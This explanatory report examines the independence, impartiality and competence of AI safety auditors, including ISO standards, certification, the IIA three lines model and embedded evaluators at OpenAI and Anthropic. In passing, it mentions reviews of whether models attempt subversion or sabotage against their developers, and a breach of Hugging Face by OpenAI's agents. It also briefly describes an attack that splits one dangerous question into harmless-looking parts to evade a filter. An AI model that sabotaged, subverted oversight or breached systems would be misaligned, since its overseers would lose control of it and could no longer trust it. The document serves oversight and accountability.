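# Independence and competence of internal and external auditors of AI safety

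## What an audit is, and what auditors must be

AI safety auditing means checking, against stated requirements, how a company that builds AI models tests them for danger and keeps that danger under control. It matters most at frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies test their own models, hire outsiders to test them too, and increasingly let outsiders examine how the company itself works. How much anyone should trust the results depends a good deal on what ties the people doing the checking have to the company and whether they understood what they were examining.

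A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as guide a user through making a pathogen or break into a computer network. A safeguard is a measure that prevents people from misusing such an ability or limits the damage, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. A safety framework is a document in which a developer commits in advance to which dangers it will test for, which results it would consider alarming and which safeguards it would then add. A system card is a report published alongside a model, in which the developer gives its own account of the tests it ran and their results.

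The vocabulary of auditing comes from older fields such as quality control and environmental management. One widely used guide is *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), usually called ISO 19011. Its publisher, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a federation of national standards bodies. The fourth edition came out on 27 May 2026 and replaces the 2018 edition.

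### Criteria, evidence and findings

ISO defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining and evaluating objective evidence to determine how far an organisation fulfils the audit criteria. Audit criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence, and they can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact or other verifiable information relevant to the criteria. The auditee is the organisation, or part of it, being audited, and the audit client is the person or body that requested the audit.

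Suppose a frontier developer promises in its safety framework to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. That promise is the audit criterion. The company's board asks a small team to check whether the company kept it over the past year. The board is the audit client, and the auditee is the part of the company that tests and releases models. The team collects a list of the year's releases with their dates, the dated test logs, the identifier of each model version tested, and the record of who approved each release.

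Say there were five releases. For four of them, the logs predate the release and the version identifiers match. For the fifth, the testers worked on an early version, and the company trained the model for another three weeks before releasing it. The team compares the evidence with the criterion and writes its audit findings: conformity for four models and nonconformity for the fifth. If the criterion were a legal duty, the terms would be "compliance" and "non-compliance". The developer may well reply that a test of an early version is still a test of the model, and everyone would then have to reread the promise. After weighing all the findings against the audit's objectives, the team reaches an audit conclusion.

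An audit's findings depend heavily on its criteria. If the company had promised only "appropriate testing", the team would have had almost nothing to check the logs against. The findings also depend on the audit's scope, which ISO defines as its extent and boundaries, including the period it covers. A model that the company uses internally and never releases falls outside this audit, however dangerous it may be. If the team had found that all five releases conformed, it would have learned that the company kept its word, but not whether the tests were any good, still less whether the models were safe. To judge the tests, it would need a criterion for their quality and someone able to apply it.

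An audit differs from an evaluation because it compares the findings with an agreed requirement, as ISO's definition specifies. If an outside body measures what a model can do but has no such requirement, it has evaluated the model. The evaluation may be more useful than many audits, but it doesn't let a reader say that the company passed or failed.

### First, second and third party

ISO classifies audits by who conducts them and for whom. In a first-party, or internal, audit, an organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a party with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer auditing its supplier, or someone acting for that party. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent auditing organisation or a public authority. Third-party audits include certification audits, accreditation assessments and audits under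 statute or regulation.

All three kinds of audit could examine the testing promise, and they might use the same criterion and evidence. The team that the board appointed is conducting a first-party audit. If a bank that plans to build its customer service on the model sends its own specialists to look at the same logs, that is a second-party audit. If a regulator sends inspectors, that is a third-party audit.

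An internal audit can be conducted "on behalf of" the organization being audited, so an outside firm can conduct a first-party audit. If a developer hires a firm to check its work for the developer's own purposes, the audit is first-party, not third-party. This makes real arrangements in AI harder to sort than the three labels suggest.

### What ISO 19011 is for, and the standards around it

ISO 19011 provides guidance on what auditors "should" do, which organisations can adapt to their size and circumstances. A developer that ignores it breaks no rule unless a law or contract makes it binding. The guidance covers audits of management systems, concentrating on first- and second-party audits. A management system is the connected elements of an organisation that establish policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them.

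A developer's safety framework, together with the staff and procedures that put it into practice, looks much like a management system, but a model does not. ISO 19011 is therefore better suited to checking whether the company ran its tests before release than to checking whether the model could help someone build a weapon. ISO allows the guidelines to be used for other kinds of audit, provided that those involved give special consideration to the competence needed and to the objectives. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), a draft from January of that year, applied this condition only to competence, and the objectives were added later. Most AI safety audits that go beyond paperwork will have to rely on the allowance for other kinds of audit, so their auditors will need to know about AI.

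ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write separate standards for certification. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015) sets requirements for the competence, consistency and impartiality of bodies that audit and certify management systems of any type. Organisations that provide, develop or use AI can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements to 17021-1 for the bodies that grant this certification.

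The developer has to satisfy 42001, and the certification body has to satisfy 17021-1 and 42006. An accreditation body, which formally recognises certification bodies as competent and impartial, can use 42006 to check the certifier. The resulting certificate covers the developer's management system and does not certify that a particular model is safe.

### The seven principles

ISO bases its guidance on seven principles, which are meant partly to help auditors who work separately reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. The table outlines each principle and applies it to the testing promise.

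| Principle | What ISO asks of auditors | Applied to the testing promise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Work honestly, accept only work they are competent to do, stay fair, and watch for influences on their judgement | An auditor who cannot read test logs declines the job |
| Fair presentation | Report truthfully, including serious obstacles and unresolved disagreements with the auditee | The auditor reports that the company withheld the logs for one model |
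| Due professional care | Apply diligence and judgement | The auditor checks the model version as well as the date |
| Confidentiality | Protect what they learn, and never use it for personal gain or against the auditee's legitimate interests | The auditor keeps the details of a hazardous test result secure |
| Independence | Stand apart from the activity under audit wherever practicable, and always act without bias or conflict of interest | The auditor neither ran the tests nor approved the release |
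| Evidence-based approach | Rely on verifiable evidence, taken from samples | The auditor opens the logs instead of taking a manager's word |
| Risk-based approach | Concentrate on what is significant for the audit client and the objectives | The auditor starts with the most capable model |

In 2018 ISO asked auditors to take care "in accordance with the importance of the task". In the 2026 edition it asks for care "irrespective of the importance of the task", so an auditor can no longer excuse careless work by calling the job minor. The principles of fair presentation and confidentiality can conflict. An auditor who finds that a simple trick defeats a model's safeguards must report the finding truthfully to those entitled to the report, but must also handle the trick itself with discretion.

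Audits commonly rely on sampling, which ISO accepts because every audit has limited time and money. Sampling works better for some parts of AI testing than for others. If a developer makes five releases in a year, an auditor can examine all of them. But a single capability test may consist of thousands of runs, and if the behaviour that matters appeared in only three, an auditor who reads fifty at random will probably miss it.

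The risk-based approach depends on the audit client, since ISO tells auditors to focus on what is significant for that client. The same auditor would examine different files for a board worried about a lawsuit than for a government worried about an epidemic.

### Independence, impartiality and competence

People often confuse independence with impartiality, partly because of how the standards are worded. ISO calls independence the basis for the impartiality of the audit and the objectivity of its conclusions, so independence is a means to impartiality. The final English draft, which went to a vote in February 2026, says auditors should be independent of the activity "wherever practicable" and should "in all cases" act free from bias and conflict of interest. The published French edition, ISO (2026), has the same condition on independence, *dans la mesure du possible*. ISO therefore allows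 for circumstances in what it expects of the auditor's position, but not in what it expects of the auditor's conduct.

ISO also loosened the independence exception for internal auditors. Under the 2018 text, internal auditors in small organisations might not be able to be fully independent, in which case every effort should be made to remove bias. The January 2025 draft widened the exception by adding "or for special cases" after small organisations. The 2026 edition dropped the reference to size, so the exception now applies whenever internal auditors cannot be independent. Its foreword lists two main changes since 2018, both about remote auditing, and does not mention this one.

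The change could matter for a frontier developer. A company with thousands of employees could hardly have claimed to be too small, but it can now argue that only four people understand a certain test and that all four helped build it. "Not possible" is still a stricter condition than "inconvenient" or "expensive", and a company with that much money would have to explain why it could not train or hire someone else.

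IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 3* (2016), a set of slides from an accreditation body, gives the certification standard's definition of impartiality as the "presence of objectivity", meaning that conflicts of interest either do not exist or the body has resolved them so that they do not harm its later work. NIST's *Impartiality*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, uses the same wording, taken from the standard for testing laboratories, whose work is closer to testing a model than a management audit is. Notes to both definitions list "independence", "fairness" and "neutrality" among the words that help to convey impartiality. When ISO/IEC (2020) revised 17000, their general vocabulary for such checks, they added impartiality and independence as separate terms. ISO defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results.

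Independence, impartiality and competence can each be present without the others. A retired accountant who owns no shares in the developer, has never worked for it and bears it no grudge is independent and impartial. But given the test logs, she may not notice that the testers allowed the model only one attempt at each problem, when a determined attacker would make hundreds. She would then accept in good faith a test that a specialist would reject.

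An auditor can be independent and competent without being impartial. For example, a campaigner who has argued for years that the company being audited should close has no ties to it and might know the technology very well, but he may still interpret every missing file as a cover-up.

An engineer who designed the tests and must judge whether they were adequate faces the problem of self-review, which is judging work that one did, designed or advised on. She might be completely honest and report her own mistakes, but outsiders can't tell her apart from a colleague who would have kept quiet. Honesty also doesn't help her catch a mistake she made because the possibility never occurred to her. A manager who ran the tests and whose bonus depends on the release date more clearly lacks independence, even though he probably knows the logs better than any outsider ever will.

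Independence is the easiest of these qualities for outsiders to check, because employment, fees, shareholdings and reporting lines leave records. Competence is harder to establish, but an auditor can demonstrate it. Impartiality is a state of mind, which nobody can inspect. That is probably why people who write rules for auditors put so much effort into independence, even though their goal is impartiality.

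An auditor cannot make up for too little competence with more independence, or the reverse. ISO lists insufficient competence and a lack of independence and impartiality among the risks that audit managers should consider when choosing a team. It also allows a team to bring in a technical expert, who supplies knowledge of the activity or product but does not act as an auditor. This would partly solve the retired accountant's problem, and it works well if the expert comes from outside the developer. If the only person who can explain the test logs is an employee of the developer, the accountant's conclusions will depend on his explanations, and her own independence will protect the audit much less than it seems to.

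## Deciding whose audit it is

Nobody can judge whether an auditor is independent without knowing whom the auditor works for. ISO sorts audits by who conducts them and for whom, but its definitions include no test for deciding on whose behalf an outside firm is acting. The answer is obvious when a car maker inspects a supplier's factory, but often not when a research group spends three weeks inside an AI company under a contract that outsiders can't read.

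### Five questions to ask

The answers to five questions usually show whom an auditor is working for.

1. Who asks for the work? This person or body is the audit client. ISO notes that in an internal audit the client can be the auditee itself, while requests for external audits can come from regulators, contracting parties or customers.
2. Who sets the criteria? A developer that hires a firm to check it against its own safety framework has chosen what it will be judged on. A law or an international standard takes most of that choice away.
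3. Who has an interest in the result? The developer always does. A customer does if it is about to rely on the model, and so does an evaluator if a harsh report could cost it the next invitation.
4. Who receives the report? The full report matters here, because a published summary may leave out the worst findings.
5. Who can end the engagement? If the developer can stop the work after an awkward finding, it also matters whether the auditor may still tell anyone.

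The developer's own staff, a customer's specialists and a regulator's inspectors are easy to classify. Outside bodies that work by agreement with the developer are harder to place, and they do a great deal of AI testing.

For these bodies, all five answers count. If the developer asked for the work, chose the criteria, is the only reader of the report and can stop the work whenever it likes, the outside body is working on the developer's behalf and the audit is first-party. If someone else set the criteria and the body can give outsiders its conclusions even when the developer dislikes them, there is a strong case for calling the audit third-party. When some answers suggest first-party and others third-party, publishing the answers is more honest than picking a label.

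The table gives typical answers for eight arrangements, but a contract can change any of these answers. A red team is a group that attacks a model to find ways to misuse it or get around its safeguards.

| Arrangement | Who asks | Who sets the criteria | Who has an interest | Who gets the full report | Who can end it | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team testing its own model | Managers | The team or its managers | The team and the developer | Managers | Managers | First-party if there are criteria; self-review either way |
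| Internal audit function | The board | The board, using company policy and law | The developer | The board | The board | First-party |
| Hired red team | The safety team | The developer, if anyone | The developer; the red team wants repeat business | The developer | The developer | First-party if there are criteria; usually an evaluation |
| Business customer's review | The customer | The customer, often in a contract | The customer | The customer | The customer; the developer within the contract | Second-party |
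| Unpaid non-profit evaluator | Either side | The evaluator, or the developer's own claims | The evaluator, which wants continued access | The developer, and sometimes the public | Either side | Third-party if it controls its questions and its report; otherwise unclear |
| Government AI institute | The government, or the developer by agreement | The institute | The government | The government and the developer | Either side, if testing is voluntary | Third-party by status; usually an evaluation |
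| Certification body | The developer | An international standard | The developer, and customers who rely on the certificate | The developer; outsiders see the certificate | The developer can leave; the certifier can withdraw the certificate | Third-party |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer, sometimes after a public promise | Both sides, by negotiation | Both sides and the public | The developer; the public sees part | Depends on the contract | Mixed; decide case by case |

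An internal audit function and a safety team are both first-party because both are inside the company, but they differ greatly. The internal auditors answer to the board and did not build the tests, which makes them more independent than the safety team.

Customer reviews are more common than they may seem. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 by default and offers Anthropic's Claude models as an option. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* (2026), outside model providers go through security and privacy reviews before Microsoft integrates their models. If those reviews compare the providers with set requirements, they are second-party audits of two frontier developers. Such audits are limited because customers check for risks to themselves. A company that sells office software may care much more about leaked documents than about whether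 the model could help someone grow a pathogen.

Government institutes appear to be third-party auditors, since ISO puts government agencies and regulators in that category. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. But it also describes participation in outside assessment as voluntary. An institute that needs a developer's invitation has the status of a public authority but can't compel an inspection. A government can also be a customer, and a defence ministry that tests a model it plans to buy is acting as a second party.

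An unpaid non-profit evaluator is not necessarily independent, though people tend to take the missing fee as proof that it is. Payment is relevant to only one of the five questions, the one about interests. The evaluator still needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models, and Brundage and colleagues list this dependence on companies' goodwill as a source of conflicts of interest.

At least one arrangement fits none of the rows. OpenAI reported that in the summer of 2025 it and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. Neither was the other's employee, customer or regulator. Second-party is the nearest fit, because ISO describes second parties as having an interest in the organisation, and a competitor has one. But the fit is poor, because a customer wants the product to be good, while a rival may gain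 from bad news about it, or from a friendly exchange in which both companies look responsible.

### When an outside firm is an internal auditor

By ISO's definition, an outside firm conducts an internal audit when it audits a developer "on behalf of" that developer. It is hard to decide when that phrase applies. Suppose a developer hires a security firm to check whether its staff follow the safety framework. The developer writes the questions, receives a confidential report and is free to shelve it. The firm has its own owners and offices and a reputation to protect, but in ISO's sense it may still be an internal auditor, because it did the work only for the developer.

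The developer therefore could not fairly tell the public that it had passed a third-party audit. The firm could use ISO's exception for internal auditors who cannot be fully independent, although people outside the company would probably hold it to the stricter expectation. The audit could still be useful, since a frank report read only by the board can do more good than a bland public one. But outsiders cannot tell whether the board's report was frank.

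The opposite reading is also reasonable. ISO describes third-party auditors as "independent auditing organizations", and a firm that shares no ownership, staff or management with the developer seems to fit that description. If the firm also has editorial control, meaning that it decides what its report says and whether to publish it, the developer cannot change the conclusions in its own favour. Companies pay accounting firms to audit their accounts, and few people would call those firms internal auditors. On this view, "on behalf of" covers contractors who fill in for the company's own staff, and a firm that exercises its own judgement is a third party.

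An audit is not a third-party audit just because the auditor is legally separate from the organisation it audits. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), prohibits certification bodies from carrying out internal audits for the clients they certify, even if they call the work an inspection or an assessment. A certification body is a separate organisation from its client, so if separateness were enough, it could never conduct an internal audit for that client and the prohibition would be unnecessary.

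The same rules are also a reason not to read "on behalf of" too broadly. A developer that wants a certificate applies for it and can withdraw. ISO/IEC still classify certification as a third-party activity, so being engaged by the auditee is not enough to make an auditor internal. Certification must count as third-party because the developer did not write the standard, the certifier can refuse the certificate, and outsiders are meant to rely on it.

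Editorial control is a better test than legal separateness, but it comes in degrees. It can vary widely even within one company, as OpenAI's recent arrangements show. METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits, each sent a researcher into OpenAI in July and August 2026 to examine how it monitors its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the content of any removals.

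In November 2026 OpenAI named four embedded assessors, whose terms also differ. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish its findings, but its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, will publish two reports. Its terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential material but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. They also let Apollo explain how any removals weaken the report.

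All these bodies are legally separate from OpenAI, so a test based on separateness would not distinguish them. They differ in who receives the report. Goodfire's work is closest to a service performed for OpenAI, and Apollo's is closest to third-party work. The summer review lies somewhere between, since the reviewers could publish but could not show readers where the gaps were.

Even full editorial control for the auditor would not settle whose audit it is, because the developer may still choose the topic. If the developer picks a narrow topic on which it expects to do well, the auditor can publish every word and still leave readers with a flattering picture. Who sets the criteria therefore matters as well as who receives the report. The most defensible reading of ISO is that an outside firm is conducting a first-party audit when the developer chooses the criteria and is the only recipient.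 The audit has a stronger claim to be third-party as outsiders gain a say over the criteria and a right to the conclusions, but ISO does not specify how much of either is enough.

### Testing without agreed criteria

Much of the work in the table is not yet an audit by anyone. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 laboratory problems that a person would have to solve to make a pathogen, and the model solves 38. Whether 38 is acceptable depends on a requirement somebody has to state. If the developer has committed in its safety framework to adding safeguards at 30, an auditor can check whether it added them. If the framework refers only to "significant" help to an attacker, two honest experts can read the same result and disagree about whether the developer kept its promise.

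Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations running them, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true. They use "assessment" for work that involves either or both. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party assessment, with deep access to non-public information, that checks developers' safety and security claims and evaluates their systems and practices against relevant standards.

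Their definition is narrower than ISO's in one way, since it leaves out internal audits, and it makes explicit that an audit can check a developer's own claim. This matters because developers make claims even where there are no shared standards, and a sufficiently definite claim can serve as a criterion. Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models. One is that the models have not attempted subversion (covert work against their developers' intentions) during internal use. A single clear counterexample would refute that. Another is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Until somebody decides how often, by whom and with what tools, an assessor can report evidence about that claim but not conformity with it.

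The best-known borderline case is METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage its work. METR was examining Anthropic's own case, so the criteria came from the developer. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of four levels in their proposed scale of how much confidence an audit can give. Yet they write in the same paper that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist". These statements are consistent only if the review is an early and partial example. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, are also among the paper's many authors, so some of the people defining the profession hope to practise it.

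Developers agree that shared criteria are missing. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. Two months later, after researchers complained that its assessors had too little access, the company said that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These two gaps are different, because a standard for embedded evaluations would govern how an assessor works, such as whom it may interview, but not how safe the model has to be. An industry could have complete procedures for assessors and still have no criteria for failing a developer.

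Evaluators do not always need to wait for criteria. A red team with an open brief can find a danger that an auditor following a checklist would miss. Brundage and colleagues draw the same lesson from penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into computer systems. They want auditors to be free to define their own measures instead of only confirming that a company did well on the ones it chose. But if an auditor sets a requirement after seeing the results, the developer can fairly object that it had no chance to meet it. Auditors can avoid most of this dispute by stating their criteria before the work starts and reporting anything else as an evaluation finding.

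### Why the public is not a party

Suppose someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and patients miss treatment. The patients did not buy the model or ask for an audit, had no say in the criteria, received no report, and could not have stopped the audit or kept it going. They have an interest in the result, perhaps the strongest of anyone, but that alone does not give them a role in the audit.

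ISO's second-party category includes audits by an "external interested party", and customers are only one example, so a patients' association could in principle hire an auditor to audit the developer. But a developer lets a customer audit it because it wants the sale, and often because a contract requires it. The association is not buying anything and has no contract with the developer, so the developer could refuse.

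Certification does not give the affected public a role either. ISO/IEC 42006 mentions "affected persons" in a rule about auditors' skills, which requires the audit team to be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed such people back to the responsible part of the management system. The rule is sensible, but it treats the people harmed as a source of evidence. The standard also covers complaints, which may let outsiders reach the certifier, but only once a certification exists. Brundage and colleagues observe that people outside the companies bear the consequences of systems they have little ability to scrutinise or contest.

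A public authority can act for these people, and a published report can inform them, but neither makes them a party to the audit. The authority decides what to examine, and readers of the report can't ask for parts that were removed. So when a developer says that an audit serves the public, it is worth checking which of the five questions have "the public", or a body answerable to it, as their answer.

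### How accredited certification works

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is the most developed third-party audit in the field. Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), warned in ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that ISO/IEC 42006, the rulebook for certifiers, applies to "a very specific audit" and should not be taken as a standard for AI auditing in general. The audit is easiest to follow through the earlier example of the developer that made five releases in a year and promised to test each one.

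An accreditation body approves the certifier before the developer is involved. Schellman, which certified Anthropic, is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, according to Anthropic (2025). Without this outside check on the certifier, there would be reason to question the value of its certificates.

The developer then applies and says which activities it wants the certificate to cover. The certifier reviews the application to decide which skills the audit team needs, whom to send and how long the audit should take. It must turn the job down if it has sold the developer advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may make a preliminary visit, but only to settle the scope and see whether the developer is ready.

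ISO/IEC also require the certifier to ask before the audit whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or records of how its controls work. If the certifier concludes that it can't audit the system adequately without that material, it must tell the client that the audit can't go ahead until they agree on access. A certifier that takes this rule seriously has a written ground for refusing to give an opinion, which most AI evaluators lack.

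The initial audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the developer's policies and risk assessments and judge whether the developer is ready for the full audit. They might find that the rule requiring every model to be tested doesn't specify who is responsible for it. In the second, they check whether the developer does what its documents describe. They pick some of the five releases, read the records and interview the staff who approved them. At this stage, the auditors should catch any model for which the developer skipped its own procedure.

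Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, people who took no part in the audit decide whether to award the certificate. This guards against auditors who have grown friendly with the developer's staff or convinced themselves of an unsupported conclusion. The certificate must identify the version of the "statement of applicability" it is based on. In this statement, the developer lists the controls it applies and explains why it leaves others out. Without the statement, a reader of the certificate does not know which controls the auditors had to look for.

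Certification normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year and a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. The certifier can also carry out special audits, narrow the certificate's scope, or suspend or withdraw it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certification in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Microsoft 365 Copilot received its certificate in March 2025, and Help Net Security described a "recertification" in May 2026 with no nonconformities. An audit at that point would normally be a surveillance audit. Anyone relying on such an announcement should find out which kind of audit it was, because a surveillance audit normally samples less than a recertification audit.

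In terms of the five questions, certification gives some control to the developer and some to outsiders, and this mixture works. The developer requests the audit, receives the detailed report and can withdraw. But an international committee sets the criteria, the certifier can refuse the certificate, and an accreditation body oversees the certifier. The developer still chooses the certifier and has a large say over the scope, which determines how much the certificate means.

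### Who holds certificates, and what they cover

Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025 and said it was one of the first frontier developers to be certified. The announcement refers to "our AI management system" but doesn't list models or products, and it directs readers to the company's trust centre for the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes an entry dated 21 October 2025, which also doesn't state a scope.

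OpenAI describes its scope more fully in *Security & privacy*, where it states that the management system covers its "consumer and business AI products and models" in its role as an AI producer and provider. The page displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge but does not name the certifier. The description leaves unclear whether the system covers a model that only OpenAI's own researchers use, since such a model is neither a consumer nor a business product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which products fall under its information-security certificate but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

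Other large suppliers' certificates have narrower scopes. Microsoft holds one, issued by a firm called Mastermind, for Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, which gives customers access to models from various developers. A separate Microsoft certificate covers 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and the company added Copilot Studio in 2026. AWS's certificate covers four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models. IBM's covers the management system for a single family of language models, Granite. A company that truthfully says it is certified may therefore mean one family of models or most of what it sells.

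The companies' descriptions are fairly careful. Microsoft says that an independent third party validated its application of the framework needed to manage the risks and opportunities of 365 Copilot. Anthropic cites independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks, and lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" as part of that framework. But a reader can easily conclude from these descriptions that somebody outside the company tested the model and found it safe.

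The auditors examined whether the developer had a working process for assessing and treating its AI risks, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The standard sets no limit on how much a model may help an attacker. The developer in the example could assess the risk of misuse on schedule, record it as acceptable, have the right manager sign the record and do the same every year. This could conform to the standard even if the underlying test was too easy to reveal what the model can do. A good auditor might question the test, but the certificate would not show that anyone had rerun it.

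Audits leave a further gap when a product is built on another company's model. The Copilot certificate covers how Microsoft manages an assistant that runs on GPT-5 or Claude. It can show that Microsoft has a process for reviewing its suppliers, but not what GPT-5 would do for a determined attacker who reaches it outside Copilot.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make parts of an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, well before the next yearly visit. Management systems change more slowly than models, so a certificate for one stays accurate longer than a model's test result. But it goes out of date faster the more a reader relies on it to judge a particular model.

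A certified company can therefore have a serious safety failure without the certificate having been wrong, since a sound process can fail in a particular case. ITPro connects OpenAI's embedded assessments to the pressure that followed its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI also lists a certified management system on its security page. The breach does not prove that the certifier erred, but it should prompt questions at the next surveillance audit about how the company assessed the risk beforehand and what it changed afterwards.

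ISO/IEC require every management system certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Certifiers must carry insurance or an equivalent, but the standard specifies that this cover is not for product liability. A company that wants a mark on its product needs a separate scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certification. That scheme can take the management system certificate into account to avoid duplicate tests. It also needs requirements for the product, and nobody has yet agreed on requirements for the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

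## Giving auditors inside a developer enough independence

An employee can be independent of the work she checks, even though she can't be fully independent of the company that pays her. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association with more than 245,000 members, publishes a widely used model for dividing up the roles and a set of standards for internal auditors. Neither is specific to AI companies.

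### The three lines

The IIA first published its model in 2013 as the "three lines of defense". In the original division, according to GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, management control is the first line, the functions that oversee risk and compliance are the second, and independent assurance is the third. Assurance is a statement based on a comparison with set criteria and meant to give people more confidence in how an organisation is run. The current version dates from 8 July 2026 and replaces an earlier position paper, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that this version keeps the core structure.

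At a frontier developer, the first line consists of the researchers who train the model, the teams that build products on it and the managers who decide when to release it. They create the risks and are responsible for managing them. The second line consists of specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first line, and it includes most of a safety team's work. The third line is the internal audit function, which reports to the board and makes no management decisions. External evaluators and certification bodies are outside all three lines.

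A safety team does first-line work when it builds a filter that goes into the product and second-line work when it tests somebody else's model for dangerous capabilities, so it does not belong wholly to the second line. In the September 2024 text of its earlier paper, the IIA described the lines as roles and accepted that one team, or even one person, could have both. But it also warned that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", regardless of whom they report to. A safety team that reports to the board would be freer to speak than one that reports to the head of product, but it would still be helping to make the decisions that an auditor has to judge.

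The commentator in GRC Report recalls IIA leaders telling him that they meant the 2013 Three Lines of Defense model to explain internal audit's place in a company, not as a framework for companies to adopt. A developer therefore doesn't make anyone independent by dividing its staff into three lines on a chart. To tell whether someone is independent, it has to check what that person built, approved or advised on.

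### How a safety team comes to judge its own work

Suppose a safety team builds a filter that reads users' questions to a model and blocks those whose answers would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. In March the team decides what the filter should catch by listing the ways it expects an attacker to ask, then trains the filter on examples of each. There is no self-review at this stage because nobody is reviewing anything yet.

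In April the same people test the filter. They write 500 harmful questions, and the filter blocks 490 of them, or 98%. But they based the questions on the list they made in March. That list leaves out an attacker who splits one dangerous question into twenty harmless-looking ones, so neither the filter nor the test covers that attack. Self-review does harm here even though everyone has been honest and the 98% is correct.

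In May the managers ask the team whether the model is ready for release. The team must judge whether its test of its own filter was good enough, and expressing doubt would mean admitting, just before a launch, that two months of work fell short. If a user gets past the filter in July, the company will probably ask the same team to find out why, because its members are the company's biology experts.

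Teams should test their own work, but it is a problem that the May decision depends only on the April test. An easy improvement would be to have someone who did not build the filter write the 500 questions. A colleague who tests for hacking abilities might think of the splitting attack, because hackers do similar things. But she would still report to the same head of safety, who may have promised the filter by May.

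Internal auditors, too, have a stake in finding that a release procedure worked if they helped design it. The IIA lets auditors give advice, but before they audit the same matter, the head of internal audit must confirm that the advice does not impair their objectivity.

### What the IIA asks for

The rules are in the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the Chartered IIA, its British affiliate. Kat Seeuws, the IIA's vice president for standards, listed the changes under way in a March 2026 presentation, *IPPF Update*. They include new guides, position statements and requirements for auditing particular topics, but no revision of the Standards themselves. The topics include cybersecurity, organisational resilience and fraud, but not AI. An internal auditor checking how well a developer protects its models from theft therefore has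 some baseline criteria from the IIA, but one checking a biology filter has to find criteria elsewhere.

The Standards bind only auditors and organisations that adopt them or must follow them for another reason. The IIA acknowledges that not every organisation must have an internal audit function.

The head of internal audit, whom the IIA calls the chief audit executive, must report directly to the board and confirm the function's independence to it at least once a year. The board and the audit head should also meet without managers at least annually. The audit head usually answers to a manager for everyday administration, preferably the chief executive. If that manager is another executive, the IIA treats auditing the activities they run as a possible impairment of independence. At an AI developer, internal audit could not credibly check safeguards while answering to the head of safety.

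The board should approve the audit plan and budget, authorise the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit, and work with managers to give the auditors unrestricted access to data, records, staff and premises. The IIA lists these as "essential conditions" for boards, whereas its requirements apply to auditors, presumably because a professional association can't give orders to a company's board. The protection against dismissal covers only the head of internal audit, so a junior auditor who annoys the head of research depends on her own boss to defend her.

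The IIA warns against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit, the number of problems they find or the revenue growth of the activity they check. It also says that investments may create a conflict of interest. This is a problem for any developer that pays its staff partly in shares, since an auditor who delays a major release might reduce the value of her own shares. The IIA's Standards do not ban such pay, but the head of internal audit would have to consider it.

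The IIA requires an auditor who has a tie that could affect her judgement to tell the head of internal audit or a supervisor. If the tie does affect her objectivity, the head must discuss it with the managers concerned, the board or both, and decide what to do. The IIA also requires disclosure if objectivity only appears to be impaired. If the problem comes to light after the audit, the head must raise it with those who relied on the result.

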